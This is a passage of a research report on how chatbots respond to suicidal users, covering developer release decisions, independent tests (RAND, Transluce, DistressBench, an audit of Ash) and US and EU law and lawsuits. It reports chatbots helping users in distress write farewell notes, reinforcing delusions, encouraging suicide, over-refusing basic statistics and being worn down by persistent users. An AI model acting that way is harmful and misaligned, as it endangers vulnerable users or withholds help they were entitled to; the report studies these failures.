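A fixed pass mark would be harder to set for self-harm than for virology. OpenAI keeps adding conversations that its models fail, so a mark of 0.90 would become stricter each time the test improved, and staff might be tempted to keep the test easy. OpenAI could avoid this by requiring a new model to do no worse on self-harm than the model it replaces, with both tested on the same version. If the new model did worse, a named person would have to explain in public why the release should go ahead. GPT-5.1 Thinking's result on images would have required such an explanation.

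It is equally hard to find out who makes the decision. OpenAI says in its *Safety evaluations hub* that it uses its test results internally as "one part" of its decisions about model safety, but it doesn't describe the other parts. Its promise after the GPT-4o episode also mentioned a review process but no person or committee. Someone at each company obviously decides that a model's handling of suicidal users is good enough, but outsiders can't easily tell who. By contrast, when OpenAI releases a model with High biological capability, they know which group recommended it.

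OpenAI's and Google's own practices show that tests of behaviour can be used to block a model. After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI introduced what it calls blocking alignment evaluations, which an Astra model must go through before staff can use it widely inside the company. Like the self-harm tests, these evaluations look at what a model tends to do. Google has gone further in one area of product safety, reporting in its Gemini 3 Pro model card that the model had met required launch thresholds for child safety. Google did not publish the thresholds, but their existence shows that a developer can make a release depend on how the model handles an everyday harm without calling that harm catastrophic.

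The reasoning that developers publish about self-harm results compares well with what they publish about frontier results. OpenAI disclosed that GPT-5.1 had become worse on tests that no outsider could have run, and Anthropic listed faults in Opus 5 that its scores alone would not have revealed. But neither company explains why a model that fails three in ten difficult conversations about suicide when run without its system prompt is ready for businesses to build on.

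## What independent tests found

Researchers outside the companies can't see how OpenAI or Anthropic decides that a model is ready, but they can test the model. Their results from 2025 and 2026 mostly show that leading chatbots now rarely encourage suicide or answer the most dangerous questions. The chatbots do worse when users express distress indirectly, when conversations are long, or when a good reply has to do more than avoid harm.

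### Which questions chatbots answer

The RAND Corporation, a US research institute, published an early test in August 2025. Its researchers wrote 30 questions about suicide and asked 13 clinical psychologists and psychiatrists to rate how risky a direct answer would be. They then asked ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini each question 100 times, as one of the researchers explained in Harvard's *How close are we to having chatbots officially offer counseling* (2025).

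HealthDay's *Chatbots do well responding to low and high risk suicide questions* reported that none of the chatbots directly answered any question in the highest of five risk categories. ChatGPT and Claude answered every question in the lowest category, which includes requests for national statistics. In the three categories in between, the chatbots' responses barely differed by level of risk. 404 Media's *ChatGPT Answered 'High Risk' Questions About Suicide, New Study Finds* reported that ChatGPT directly answered high-risk questions 78% of the time, but hesitated to answer a request for online resources for someone with suicidal thoughts.

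Gemini was instead too cautious. Its odds of answering directly were about a tenth of ChatGPT's, and it often did not give even basic statistics. Lead author Ryan McBain suggested that Google might have "gone overboard", according to The Independent's *Study says AI chatbots inconsistent in handling suicide-related queries*.

RAND's researchers recorded whether a chatbot answered but did not rate the quality of the answer, which makes results for the middle risk categories hard to interpret. For example, one medium-risk question comes from someone who has suicidal thoughts and wants advice, and a chatbot that avoids answering it is not obviously safer than one that answers well.

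Stamatis and colleagues later asked three newer OpenAI models the same questions, without a system prompt. GPT-5 directly answered 34% of questions in the second-highest risk category, GPT-5.1 79% and GPT-5.2 56%, so newer models were not steadily more cautious. GPT-5.1 also answered 14% of questions in the highest category, mostly because of a single question.

Test results depend as much on the questions as on the model, so a developer could truthfully quote very different results for the same model. GPT-5.1 replied safely every time to one published set of plainly unsafe requests covering suicide, self-injury and eating disorders. It gave harmful replies 44% of the time to ten self-harm prompts from the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group.

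### Helping with a task and missing the distress

A model can refuse every dangerous question and still help a suicidal person with a request that sounds harmless. Transluce, a San Francisco non-profit that studies AI behaviour, looked for this in more than 50,000 simulated multi-turn conversations. Axios' *Study* (2026) reports that the simulated users showed suicidal thinking, psychosis or mania, and that Transluce measured 14 kinds of behaviour in each model. Digital Trends reported that the tests covered 77 model variants.

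OpenAI and Anthropic helped Transluce make these users realistic by scanning their own users' chats and sending it anonymised patterns, but not the conversations. This probably improved the test, since few outsiders know how people in crisis write to a chatbot. It also let two of the companies under test choose part of the material, and nobody outside them can check what they left out.

The results published in August 2026 show a large improvement on the worst behaviour. Current chatbots almost never explicitly encouraged suicide. Older models such as GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 had reinforced delusions in up to 82% of simulated chats. Chinese models did worse overall and rarely directed people to human support.

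Most models helped too readily with creative writing about suicide, farewell notes and practical preparations for death, even when the user's distress should have been apparent. Transluce's chief scientist, Sarah Schwettmann, told Axios that models "aren't great at detecting that". OpenAI's rule on fiction depends on whether the context suggests a credible risk, so it gives little protection if the model doesn't detect that context.

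The same reply often urged the person to seek support and supplied the text they had asked for. That is better than supplying it without expressing concern, as older models tended to do, but a test that only checks for a helpline would pass such a reply. Neither news report gives how often models made this mistake, so it could be anywhere from occasional to usual.

Seattle-based Mpathic reached a similar conclusion with a different method. It had 50 licensed clinicians design 300 role plays about suicide, each 10 to 15 turns long, and ran them on six major models. Axios' *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues* (2026) reported that the models mostly avoided dangerous answers but struggled when signs of risk were subtle or emerged over a long conversation.

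### Recognising a crisis and acting on it

The research Nix reported in October 2026 comes from Scale AI, which supplies AI developers with training data and tests. *DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout and colleagues, 2026) tested 25 models on 718 conversations about suicide and self-harm. Nineteen licensed clinicians and crisis counsellors wrote the users' messages, according to UA.News' *Chatbots failed to direct people in crisis to help*.

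Each conversation has its own list of 6 to 20 things a good reply should do. A language model drafted most of the lists, and the clinicians reworded nearly nine in ten of the model's entries and added many more. They gave each entry a weight from 1 to 20. A model's score is the weight of the entries it satisfies divided by the total weight. In an example Scale AI invented to show the format, acknowledging the person's pain has a weight of 12 and giving the 988 lifeline has a weight of 18. If these were the only two entries, a reply that acknowledged the pain but left out the lifeline would score 12 out of 30, or 40%.

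Three language models grade each reply, and the majority decides. On a sample of 75 conversations, their grades agreed with individual clinicians' grades (kappa 0.73) more than the clinicians' grades agreed with one another (0.64). This suggests the automated grades are about as dependable as an expert's, at least for individual items on the grading list. Rein and colleagues found only weak evidence that the total score matches a clinician's overall opinion of a reply.

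The best model scored 88.4%, the median model 71.4% and the weakest 41.2%. Clinicians' example replies scored 98.7%, but the clinicians could see the list when they prepared them. The median model scored high on avoiding harmful content (94.5%) and avoiding moralising (98.2%), but much lower on giving people the right resources (70.3%) and offering steps to reduce their distress (46.0%).

The study's best-known figure concerns conversations in which a model met every requirement for recognising the crisis. Rein and colleagues found that in 35.3% of these, the model then missed at least one resource step the clinicians wanted. Most of these replies did offer help, although UA.News described them as not directing people to help at all. When Rein and colleagues examined 200 of the conversations, 94.5% contained some route to human help, and 77% named a crisis line or an emergency service. The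 usual fault was incomplete or generic guidance.

Only 5.5% of the 200 offered no route to help. If the same share holds across the full 35.3%, models left the person without any route to help in about 2% of the crises they recognised. This estimate excludes roughly a third of the test conversations, in which the model failed at least one requirement for recognising the crisis and the rate may well be higher.

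Models also scored about the same as the danger became more urgent, averaging 70.0% when the user was planning self-harm and 71.9% when the user was acting on a plan. One model, as served by its provider, returned no response in 7.5% of conversations. This happened in 34.2% of conversations about escalating agitation but only 0.8% of those about planning suicide. A test that counts refusals as safe would have counted all of these empty responses as safe.

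Some of the low scores may reflect disagreement about what a good reply contains. Rein and colleagues showed models their own reply alongside one that met a requirement theirs had missed, and asked which was better to send. Of the lost weight, 85% came from requirements that a model could apply correctly when told about them, even though it did not prefer the reply that met them. The models' answers often included arguments that leaving something out had been right. Teaching models to understand the requirements would therefore not be enough, because someone has to decide whose judgement they should follow.

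Developers and clinicians do not fully agree on whether a model should say it is not a clinician. DistressBench rewards this statement, which the median model made only 8.3% of the time, but OpenAI includes a similar disclaimer in one of its examples of a bad reply. The requirement is also common in DistressBench partly because the model that drafted the lists of requirements put it in every one, so a low score on it is not very worrying.

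Longer replies also tend to score higher. Meta's Muse Spark 1.2 ranked first with a median reply of 747 words, more than twice the usual length, but fell to seventh when Rein and colleagues adjusted for length. Anthropic's experts had considered overlong replies a fault in Claude Opus 5.

There is also a possible conflict of interest, because Meta, whose models took the top three places, bought a 49% stake in Scale AI in 2025. One of the three graders was also a Meta model. But a second panel without any Meta model produced the same top five in the same order, so a biased grader is unlikely to explain the result.

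### Teenagers and consumer apps

DistressBench sends its conversations straight to the models, not through the companies' apps. Common Sense Media, a non-profit that reviews technology for families, and Stanford Medicine's Brainstorm Lab tested the apps in November 2025. Experts posed as teenagers on ChatGPT, Gemini, Meta AI and Claude, using teen accounts and parental controls where available. They sent thousands of messages that showed distress or an active crisis.

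The chatbots did fairly well in short exchanges that mentioned suicide or self-harm openly, but their performance "degraded dramatically" in longer conversations, according to the report quoted in Futurism's *Report Finds That Leading Chatbots Are a Disaster for Teens*. They missed signs that a friend or teacher might have noticed, and the testers concluded that all four chatbots were unsafe for the full range of mental health conditions that affect young people.

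That conclusion covers psychosis, eating disorders and several other conditions, so it isn't specific to self-harm. The assessment is good evidence that teen accounts and parental controls were not enough in 2025, but it predates ChatGPT for Teens by nine months, so it can't show whether that separate version has fixed the problem.

Two academic studies tested chatbots with simulated teenagers. One was published in *JAMA Network Open* in October 2025. In that study, general chatbots failed to refer the user to suitable resources in about 25% of conversations, according to Science News' *As teens in crisis turn to AI chatbots, simulated chats highlight risks*. Companion chatbots, which play a character, did worse. The researchers did not compare the chatbots with clinicians, who might also have missed some referrals.

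The other, *Development, Validation and AI Chatbot Evaluation* (2026), scored how much of the recommended content four chatbots covered in conversations about anxiety and depression. The chatbots covered more of it for moderate cases than for severe ones. Like the DistressBench result on urgency, this is worrying because the people at most risk did not get the most complete replies.

### An audit of 20,000 real conversations

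Four members of Slingshot AI's staff and two academics audited the company's chatbot, Ash. Their study is the least independent one here, but the only one based on what real users wrote. Stamatis and colleagues took 10,000 conversations from September 2025 and another 10,000 from December, and had a language model screen each one four times.

For September, clinical psychologists read every conversation that the screening model had flagged at least once and Ash's own classifier had not flagged. Of these 276 conversations, 45 contained a real risk, and Ash had given crisis resources in 42 of the 45. For December, the psychologists read a conversation only if the screening model had flagged it at least three times out of four. Of these 68 conversations, 35 contained a real risk, and Ash had given crisis resources in all 35. The December result is weaker evidence than it looks, because the psychologists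 read fewer doubtful cases under the stricter rule.

All three failures involved self-injury. One user's last message was only an abbreviation. Another promised Ash that they would contact someone but received no helpline number. In the third conversation, Ash calmed the user without giving any resources, and the user later left grateful feedback. On DistressBench, that reply would probably have earned credit for reducing distress but lost credit for the missing resources.

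Stamatis and colleagues report the three failures as 0.015% of all conversations. Almost any product would look good on this measure, because most conversations contained no risk. The failures are better compared with the conversations in which someone was at risk. Among the conversations that the screening model flagged, Ash's classifier had caught 456, and the psychologists found 80 more that involved risk. If all 456 involved real risk, the three failures are about 0.6% of 536 conversations. If only half did, the rate is about 1%. Both rates are low, but they are minimums.

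The audit also shows how much the product depends on having two safeguards, the classifier and the chatbot itself. The classifier alone missed 80 of at most 536 conversations with a real risk, or about 15%. The chatbot caught 77 of those 80. One user had invented a code of shapes and colours for self-harm and the strength of the urge. The classifier did not react to later messages in this code, but the chatbot understood them and offered crisis resources.

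Stamatis and colleagues conclude that test sets produce far higher failure rates than real use, but their own results support this only in part. Their summary gives Ash failure rates of 0.4% to 11.27% on the suicide and self-injury tests. The upper figure is the share of RAND's 30 questions that Ash answered directly, so a correct answer to a harmless question about statistics counts as a failure. Ash answered only about 5% of the lowest-risk questions, and leaving such questions unanswered is a different fault from giving dangerous answers.

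Ash gave harmful replies 0.4% of the time on the self-harm prompts from the Center for Countering Digital Hate, no higher than the failure rate in the audit. The rate rose to 10% after a follow-up message designed to weaken Ash's safeguards. The test was much harsher than real use mainly when it included this kind of message, which few people in distress would send.

### Why the results differ

The studies tested different parts of the system, and their headline figures answer different questions.

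| Study | Who wrote the users' messages | Length | What it tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAND, 2025 | Researchers | One message | Whether the chatbot answers a risky question |
| Common Sense Media and Stanford, 2025 | Experts posing as teenagers | Short and long chats | Consumer apps, with parental controls where available |
| Transluce, 2026 | Simulated users | Several turns | The model's replies, including its help with tasks |
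| DistressBench, 2026 | Clinicians and crisis counsellors | One to five messages | How complete the model's last reply is |
| Audit of Ash, 2026 | Real users | Whole conversations | Whether the model or the banner provided crisis resources |

Much of the gap between the failure rates of 35% in DistressBench and 0.015% for Ash comes from different definitions of failure. A reply that names a crisis line but leaves out a safety step can fail in DistressBench, but would pass in the Ash audit. Counting only people who received no route to help gives about 2% for the models in DistressBench and about 1% for Ash. Neither figure is exact, but they are close enough that the studies do not really contradict each other.

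Someone using Claude.ai may see a helpline banner even if Claude's reply leaves out the helpline, so testing the model alone can make the app look worse than it is. But a banner doesn't calm the user down or take back a farewell note the model has just helped write, so Transluce's findings and the low DistressBench scores for reducing distress remain a concern even for apps with good banners.

Models probably respond less well in longer conversations, though the evidence is weaker than the agreement between studies suggests. In DistressBench, models scored 74.2% on single messages and 68.5% on longer conversations, but nearly all the longer conversations had just three user messages, written in advance. The longer cases may also have been harder for reasons other than length. Rein and colleagues tried to identify the turn at which replies got worse, but gave up because clinicians hardly agreed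 in their ratings of individual turns.

Trained testers tried to make a small Google model misbehave in 20 conversations of about 40 exchanges each, and recorded a violation in 18. This shows that a persistent person can wear down that model's safeguards, but not how often the safeguards fail for someone who isn't trying to break them.

Real users differ from simulated ones in ways that could raise or lower the failure rate. Most aren't testing the chatbot, which makes its task easier, but some express themselves in ways no test writer would think of, like the user with the colour code. People who choose a mental health app and agree to share their data may also be more open about their feelings than someone who mentions suicide to ChatGPT in the middle of a question about work. A low failure rate for Ash is therefore weak evidence about general chatbots.

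None of these studies followed people after the conversation to see whether they got help. According to UA.News, Kelly Zuromski of Crisis Text Line, a 24-hour US text service, said some people had already contacted it after learning about it from a chatbot. She said it was still unclear how effective such referrals are.

OpenAI and Anthropic could answer some of the open questions by auditing ChatGPT and Claude as Slingshot AI audited Ash, using clinicians they do not employ. The clinicians would also need to read a random sample of unflagged conversations, which is the only way to estimate how many people at risk go undetected. OpenAI estimates that 0.15% of users are at risk in a given week, so the sample would have to be very large to include more than a few of them.

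## What the law requires for catastrophic risk and for self-harm

In September 2026, California became the first US state to require independent audits of companion chatbots, though the audits cover only child safety. The requirement belongs to a group of laws on how chatbots interact with users. Other laws cover catastrophic risks from the most powerful models, and they omit self-harm almost as completely as the companies' own frontier frameworks do.

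### Catastrophic risk in California and New York

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, was the first US law on frontier AI safety. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026, according to a briefing by the law firm Goodwin, *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). Newsom had vetoed a stricter bill in 2024. SB 53 places its heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations.

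*California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the full text of the law archived by AGORA, defines catastrophic risk as the risk that a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evading the control of its developer or user, or committing a cyberattack, murder, assault, extortion or theft without meaningful human oversight.

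The list of covered conduct excludes self-harm more firmly than the required number of victims does. Even if a court counted many suicides after one faulty update as a single incident, the chatbot would not have helped with a weapon, launched a cyberattack or escaped anyone's control. The law's list of crimes also omits encouraging suicide.

SB 53 requires a large developer to write, publish and follow its own framework, which must cover its thresholds and safeguards and how it reviews them before deploying a model. The law itself sets no capability thresholds and no rule on when a developer must hold back a model. With each new model, the developer must also publish summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments, and it can do so in a system card. It has 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death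 or serious injury, the developer must alert a suitable authority within 24 hours.

Only California's attorney general can sue over violations of SB 53, and each violation carries a penalty of up to $1 million. A developer violates the law if it fails to follow its own framework, so California can penalise OpenAI for breaking a promise in its framework's rules on biological weapons. SB 53 does not make promises in a company's post about suicide prevention enforceable. A developer could publish a system card with no self-harm results and still comply with the law.

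New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, known as the RAISE Act, takes effect on 1 January 2027. The bill the legislature passed in June 2025 covered harm to at least 100 people, again through weapons or a model's autonomous crimes. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after agreeing on amendments that brought it much closer to SB 53. New York gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident and allows penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. These provisions make the law tougher than SB 53 on catastrophic risk but do not extend it to self-harm.

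### Could Europe's wider list reach self-harm?

The European Union's AI Act requires companies with the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks". A Code of Practice published in July 2025 gives them one way to comply. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole Code, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta declined to sign.

Signatories must always assess four risks, the same four domains as in OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework. They must also look for other systemic risks. The Code lists broad types to consider, starting with risks to public health, and its examples include public mental health. A chatbot that deepened thousands of users' despair would fit that description.

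However, the risk must also meet the AI Act's definition of systemic risk, which means it must be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, have a significant impact on the EU market, and be able to spread at scale. A chatbot with hundreds of millions of users meets the scale condition, but the danger is not clearly specific to advanced models, since older and weaker ones have often responded worse to suicidal users. Arguably, though, only a fairly capable model can gain enough of a person's trust that they confide in it regularly.

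The company is the first to judge whether self-harm is a systemic risk, subject to supervision by the EU's AI Office. If it decided that self-harm was one, it would have to define an acceptable level of that risk and could release a model only if the risk stayed within that level. The Code therefore allows a release condition for self-harm but does not clearly require one.

The EU's incident rules are more likely to apply to self-harm. Under the AI Act, a serious incident occurs if an AI system directly or indirectly leads to one person's death or serious harm to their health. The Code gives signatories 10 days to make a first report of a death if they have established, or reasonably suspect, that their model was a cause. They have 15 days for serious harm to someone's physical or mental health.

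In Europe, a company might therefore have to report a single suicide that it would not have to report under SB 53. But suicide usually has several causes, so a company can often find grounds to doubt that its model was one of them. The European rule would work better if the AI Office explained what evidence from a conversation is enough for a reasonable suspicion.

### What the chatbot laws require

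Newsom signed California's SB 243 on 13 October 2025, two weeks after he signed SB 53. The text, in LegiScan's *Companion chatbots* (2025), sets no minimum for victims, computing power or revenue. It covers AI systems that give human-like responses and can meet a user's social needs, for example by sustaining a relationship over several conversations. This definition depends on what a system can do, so it probably includes ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, even though their developers offer them as general assistants.

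The law exempts some chatbots, including those used only for customer service. If a customer tells a bank's chatbot that his debts make him want to die, he therefore has to rely on the model's own rules. The law's duties fall on whoever makes the chatbot available to Californians, so a company that builds a wellness app on Claude would probably need its own crisis protocol.

Under SB 243, operators may not let a companion chatbot talk to users unless they maintain a protocol for preventing it from producing "suicidal ideation, suicide, or self-harm content". The protocol must include a notice that refers users who express suicidal thoughts or self-harm to a crisis service, such as a hotline or text line. Operators must publish details of the protocol on their websites.

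This requirement is formally stricter than SB 53, because a company may offer the chatbot only if it has a protocol. In practice it is easy to meet, because the legislature did not specify how many people at risk a protocol must detect or how good the chatbot's replies must be. A company whose banner often failed to appear could argue that it still had a protocol.

The wording could also make operators too cautious. Read literally, "content about suicide" includes a supportive reply to someone with suicidal thoughts. A cautious lawyer might advise an operator to block the subject and show only a phone number, although a bare refusal can leave someone in crisis feeling abandoned. A narrower duty to prevent content that encourages or enables self-harm would have avoided this problem.

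From 1 July 2027, operators must report annually to California's Office of Suicide Prevention. They must say how many crisis referrals they issued in the previous calendar year and describe their protocols for detecting and responding to suicidal thinking. The office will publish data from the reports. Operators must measure suicidal thinking with evidence-based methods, but they don't have to report how many people their classifiers missed or how many contacted a helpline.

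A count of referrals is hard to interpret by itself. It could rise because more users were in distress, or because the company gained users or lowered its classifier's cut-off. Reports would be far more useful if they also gave the number of users and the results of a clinical audit.

People injured by a violation of SB 243 can sue for actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. SB 53 instead leaves enforcement to the attorney general.

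New York's law on AI companions took effect on 5 November 2025. It covers systems designed to simulate a sustained human relationship, for instance by remembering past conversations and asking unprompted questions about the user's feelings. Because the definition depends on what a system is designed to do, a general assistant is less certain to qualify than under California's law. Operators must make reasonable efforts to detect suicidal thoughts and self-harm, and refer the user to a crisis service. They must also remind users at least every three hours that they are not talking to a human. California requires this reminder only for users the operator knows are minors.

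### New laws in 2026

California went further for children with SB 1119, which Newsom signed on 10 September 2026. Lawmakers named it Adam's Law after Adam Raine. Besides audits, the law requires operators of companion chatbots to assess risks annually, offer parental controls, maintain crisis protocols and tell parents when a child disables safety settings, according to Mondaq's *California Signs Nation-Leading AI Chatbot And Social Media Laws*.

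Operators must notify parents in certain cases if a child threatens self-harm, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Newsom signs bills that aim to make social media, AI chatbots safer* (2026). Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom signed 13 new laws to protect kids from technology* (2026) reported that the law also limits the time young people can spend on AI platforms and restricts targeted advertising. OpenAI, which already sent alerts to parents with linked accounts, publicly supported the bill.

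In October 2025, hours after signing a chatbot law, Governor Newsom vetoed the California bill that came closest to setting a release condition based on a model's behaviour. According to CBS News' *Newsom signs new laws to protect kids from social media*, the bill would have let companies offer chatbots to under-18s only if they could ensure that the chatbots would not encourage self-harm or engage in sexual conversations. No developer's published results come close to guaranteeing this, so the bill would probably have kept most chatbots from minors. A maximum failure rate on an agreed test would have been a more workable condition.

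Newsom signed SB 867, which prohibits companies for four years from making or selling toys with chatbots for children under 16.

Federal law has moved more slowly. The Senate Judiciary Committee advanced the GUARD Act on 30 April 2026, according to Analytics Insight's *State AGs Probe OpenAI Over Safety, Privacy, and Child Risks*. The bill would ban AI companions that simulate relationships with minors. Thirty-six attorneys general wrote to Congress in November 2025 to oppose a moratorium on state AI laws, according to Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots*. The following month, President Donald Trump issued an executive order to limit state regulation.

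The table compares the main duties under these laws.

| Law | What triggers the duties | Required document | Reporting | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, California | Catastrophic risk: more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, in one incident and by a listed route | Published framework; transparency report with each new model | Critical incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | Up to $1 million per violation |
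| RAISE Act, New York, from 2027 | Catastrophic risk, in terms close to California's | Published framework | Incidents within 72 hours | Up to $1 million, then $3 million |
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Systemic risk from the most capable models | Safety framework and a report on each model, sent to the AI Office | A death within 10 days; serious harm to health within 15 | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
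| SB 243, California | Offering a companion chatbot | Published crisis protocol | Annual, from 1 July 2027 | Actual damages or $1,000 per violation, through private suits |
| Companion law, New York | Offering an AI companion | Crisis protocol | No annual report | Up to $15,000 a day |
| SB 1119, California | Offering a companion chatbot to children | Independent audit, annual risk assessment and crisis protocol | Alerts to parents in certain cases | Civil liability |

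### Lawsuits by families

Families can sue over a death under ordinary negligence and product liability law, without relying on these statutes. Adam Raine's parents did so in August 2025, before SB 243 became law. They claim that ChatGPT sometimes deterred their son from seeking help and answered his questions about suicide, according to Semafor's *A new lawsuit against OpenAI could challenge rule protecting online content* (2025). They also claim that OpenAI intentionally designed GPT-4o to foster psychological dependency. In an amended complaint, they added the claim that OpenAI had loosened its rule on self-harm.

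Particle News' *State bills in Oregon and Ohio seek to police AI chatbots* reported that OpenAI at first admitted its safeguards can weaken in long conversations, but has since denied wrongdoing and argued that Adam bypassed them. That argument may matter legally, but it is less persuasive as a defence of the product. A suicidal person has a strong motive to persist after a refusal, so a developer should expect some users to do this and design for them.

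Another possible defence is Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which protects online platforms from liability for what their users post. It fits chatbots poorly because the company's own model writes the reply. Sam Altman told a Senate hearing in 2023 that he did not think Section 230 was the right framework.

An early ruling in Florida also went against Character.AI, a company whose chatbots play characters. A mother had sued it over her teenage son's death. The company argued that the First Amendment protected its chatbot's output as speech, but the judge found that its lawyers had not explained why the output was speech. She did not directly address Section 230. Google was also a defendant because of its ties to Character.AI. In January 2026 the two companies agreed to settle the case and several similar suits, so the case will not produce a final ruling on either question.

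In March 2026, a father alleged in a separate federal lawsuit against Google in California that Gemini had drawn his adult son into a delusion and encouraged his suicide. Google replied that Gemini had told the man it was an AI and referred him to a crisis line many times. If both accounts are accurate, the case shows that crisis-line referrals may achieve little when the rest of the conversation encourages suicide.

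OpenAI faces dozens of private suits over suicides, mental health crises and violence. The advocacy group Tech Justice Law and its co-counsel had already filed a dozen suits when they filed four more in San Francisco on 14 October 2026, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026). California's courts have combined many of the earlier cases in a coordinated proceeding, No. 5431, and the group expects the new ones to join it. Coordination lets one judge decide questions the cases share, so an early decision about what a chatbot developer owes its users could affect many families.

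### Lawsuits by states

On 1 June 2026, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI. It accuses the company and Sam Altman of marketing ChatGPT to the public, including children, while concealing serious risks (Florida Attorney General, *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*). The complaint has ten counts, including negligence and public nuisance, and seeks up to $10,000 per violation (PPC Land, *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks*, 2026). OpenAI pointed to its age prediction and stronger protections for minors.

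Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate but coordinated suits against OpenAI on 14 October. Bernard and Hendrix explain that the states mainly accuse OpenAI of making unfounded claims of safety while its products caused harm, such as by encouraging suicide or failing to discourage it, reinforcing delusions and giving dangerous medical advice. The states want courts to order changes to how ChatGPT treats young users, and are seeking penalties, damages and some of OpenAI's profits, according to Geo News' *OpenAI faces yet another legal challenge* (2026).

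OpenAI responded that it had built protections for children into ChatGPT and would keep improving them. Some of the alleged incidents may predate ChatGPT for Teens, according to *Eight US States Sue OpenAI Over ChatGPT's Child Safety Failures*, an Associated Press report carried by Outlook India. The states rightly argue that adding safeguards does not prove the chatbot is now safe enough, but courts will have to separate what OpenAI did before August from what its product does now.

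Texas has also sued OpenAI and Altman under its law against deceptive trade practices. The state's claims include that ChatGPT encouraged vulnerable users towards self-harm, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Texas sues OpenAI over ChatGPT safety claims and alleged harm to minors*. OpenAI replied that it works with experts to improve its safeguards and wants rules that apply to the whole industry and "not just one company".

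Oregon sued OpenAI for $2.035 billion on 17 November in Multnomah County Circuit Court. In its press release, reprinted as *AG takes action against Open AI* (Oregon Attorney General, 2026), the state accuses the company of misleading the public about how safe ChatGPT is for children, failing to disclose serious safety problems and marketing unfairly to minors. It also alleges negligence, unjust profit and public nuisance.

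Oregon's complaint also alleges that children can easily bypass the safeguards in ChatGPT for Teens and that the product did not alert parents when a young user asked about suicide or self-harm, according to KLCC's *Oregon AG sues OpenAI, claims company knowingly endangers teens* (2026). Attorney General Dan Rayfield said that no specific incident in Oregon had prompted the suit. OpenAI again cited its parental controls, break reminders and protections for minors, and called for industry-wide policies.

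These allegations are recent, and no court has yet decided whether they are true. Consumer protection claims depend heavily on what OpenAI knew and what it told the public, so its published test results are important evidence. A system card that reports a poor self-harm score shows that the company knew about a problem and also that it disclosed the problem. If courts gave more weight to the knowledge than to the disclosure, developers would have a reason to publish less, and SB 53 would not stop them because it requires them to publish results only for catastrophic risks.

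The legislatures treated self-harm and catastrophic risk separately, but a single state complaint can cover both a teenager's conversations with a chatbot and risks that OpenAI handles under its Preparedness Framework. Alongside their claims about suicide, the eight states raise OpenAI's autonomous agents and the Hugging Face breach, and Iowa has a separate count on testing such agents. The states also want to restrict OpenAI from developing self-improving models unless it can ensure that they are aligned with human values.

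California sued on similar grounds the day before Oregon did, but over the breach alone. Its suit accuses OpenAI of creating a public nuisance and breaking a law on unfair or fraudulent business practices, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). OpenAI told the Associated Press, in *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), that the suit singled it out for a problem every major AI lab had identified. A public nuisance claim does not require 50 victims in one incident, so states can use it against catastrophic or self-harm risks. But such a suit usually comes after something has gone wrong, while SB 53 and SB 243 impose duties in advance.

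### Product changes that followed legal pressure

Several of OpenAI's protections for teenagers appeared within months of a lawsuit, an official warning or a new law.

| Legal pressure | Later product change |
|---|---|
| Raine lawsuit, August 2025; warning from attorneys general, by early September | Parental controls and alerts, September 2025 |
| SB 243 signed, October 2025; letter from 42 attorneys general, 10 December | Principles for under-18s in the Model Spec, December 2025; age prediction, January 2026 |
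| Florida lawsuit and an investigation by several states, June 2026 | ChatGPT for Teens, August 2026 |

In their December letter, the 42 attorneys general told OpenAI, Google, Meta, Microsoft and others to improve their chatbots' quality control and add safeguards, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *AG Sunday Leads Coalition of 42 Attorneys General* (2025). Idaho Business Review's *Attorneys general warn OpenAI and other tech companies to improve chatbot safety* (2025) reported that the earlier warning also drew attention to Meta, which had recently begun blocking its chatbots from discussing suicide and self-harm with teenagers and directing the teenagers to expert resources instead.

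The order of events does not prove that legal pressure caused the changes. OpenAI was already consulting physicians by August 2025, and an age-prediction system takes time to build and test. Press coverage, competition and the company's own research could have led to the same features. With so many lawsuits and letters in two years, almost any change would have come soon after one of them.

The evidence is better for Inflection AI, whose crisis protocol cites California's law on companion chatbots. For OpenAI, internal messages showing when staff proposed each feature and why managers approved it would be more informative than the dates. The lawsuits may reveal some of those messages.

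## Arguments for and against making self-harm a frontier risk domain

No US law makes a chatbot's release depend on how well it responds to suicidal users, and the European code only arguably does. A developer could impose such a rule on itself by adding self-harm to its frontier framework. When OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, advertised the job of running the company's framework, he named models' effect on mental health alongside their growing skill at finding security flaws, as quoted in PYMNTS's *OpenAI Seeks AI Safety-Focused 'Head of Preparedness'* (2025). Of these two dangers, OpenAI tracks only the one to security.

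### Self-harm against OpenAI's criteria

OpenAI does not appear to have published an assessment of self-harm against its five criteria, and the reasons it gave in April 2025 concern persuasion. The reading of the criteria below is this report's own, and OpenAI might reach different conclusions.

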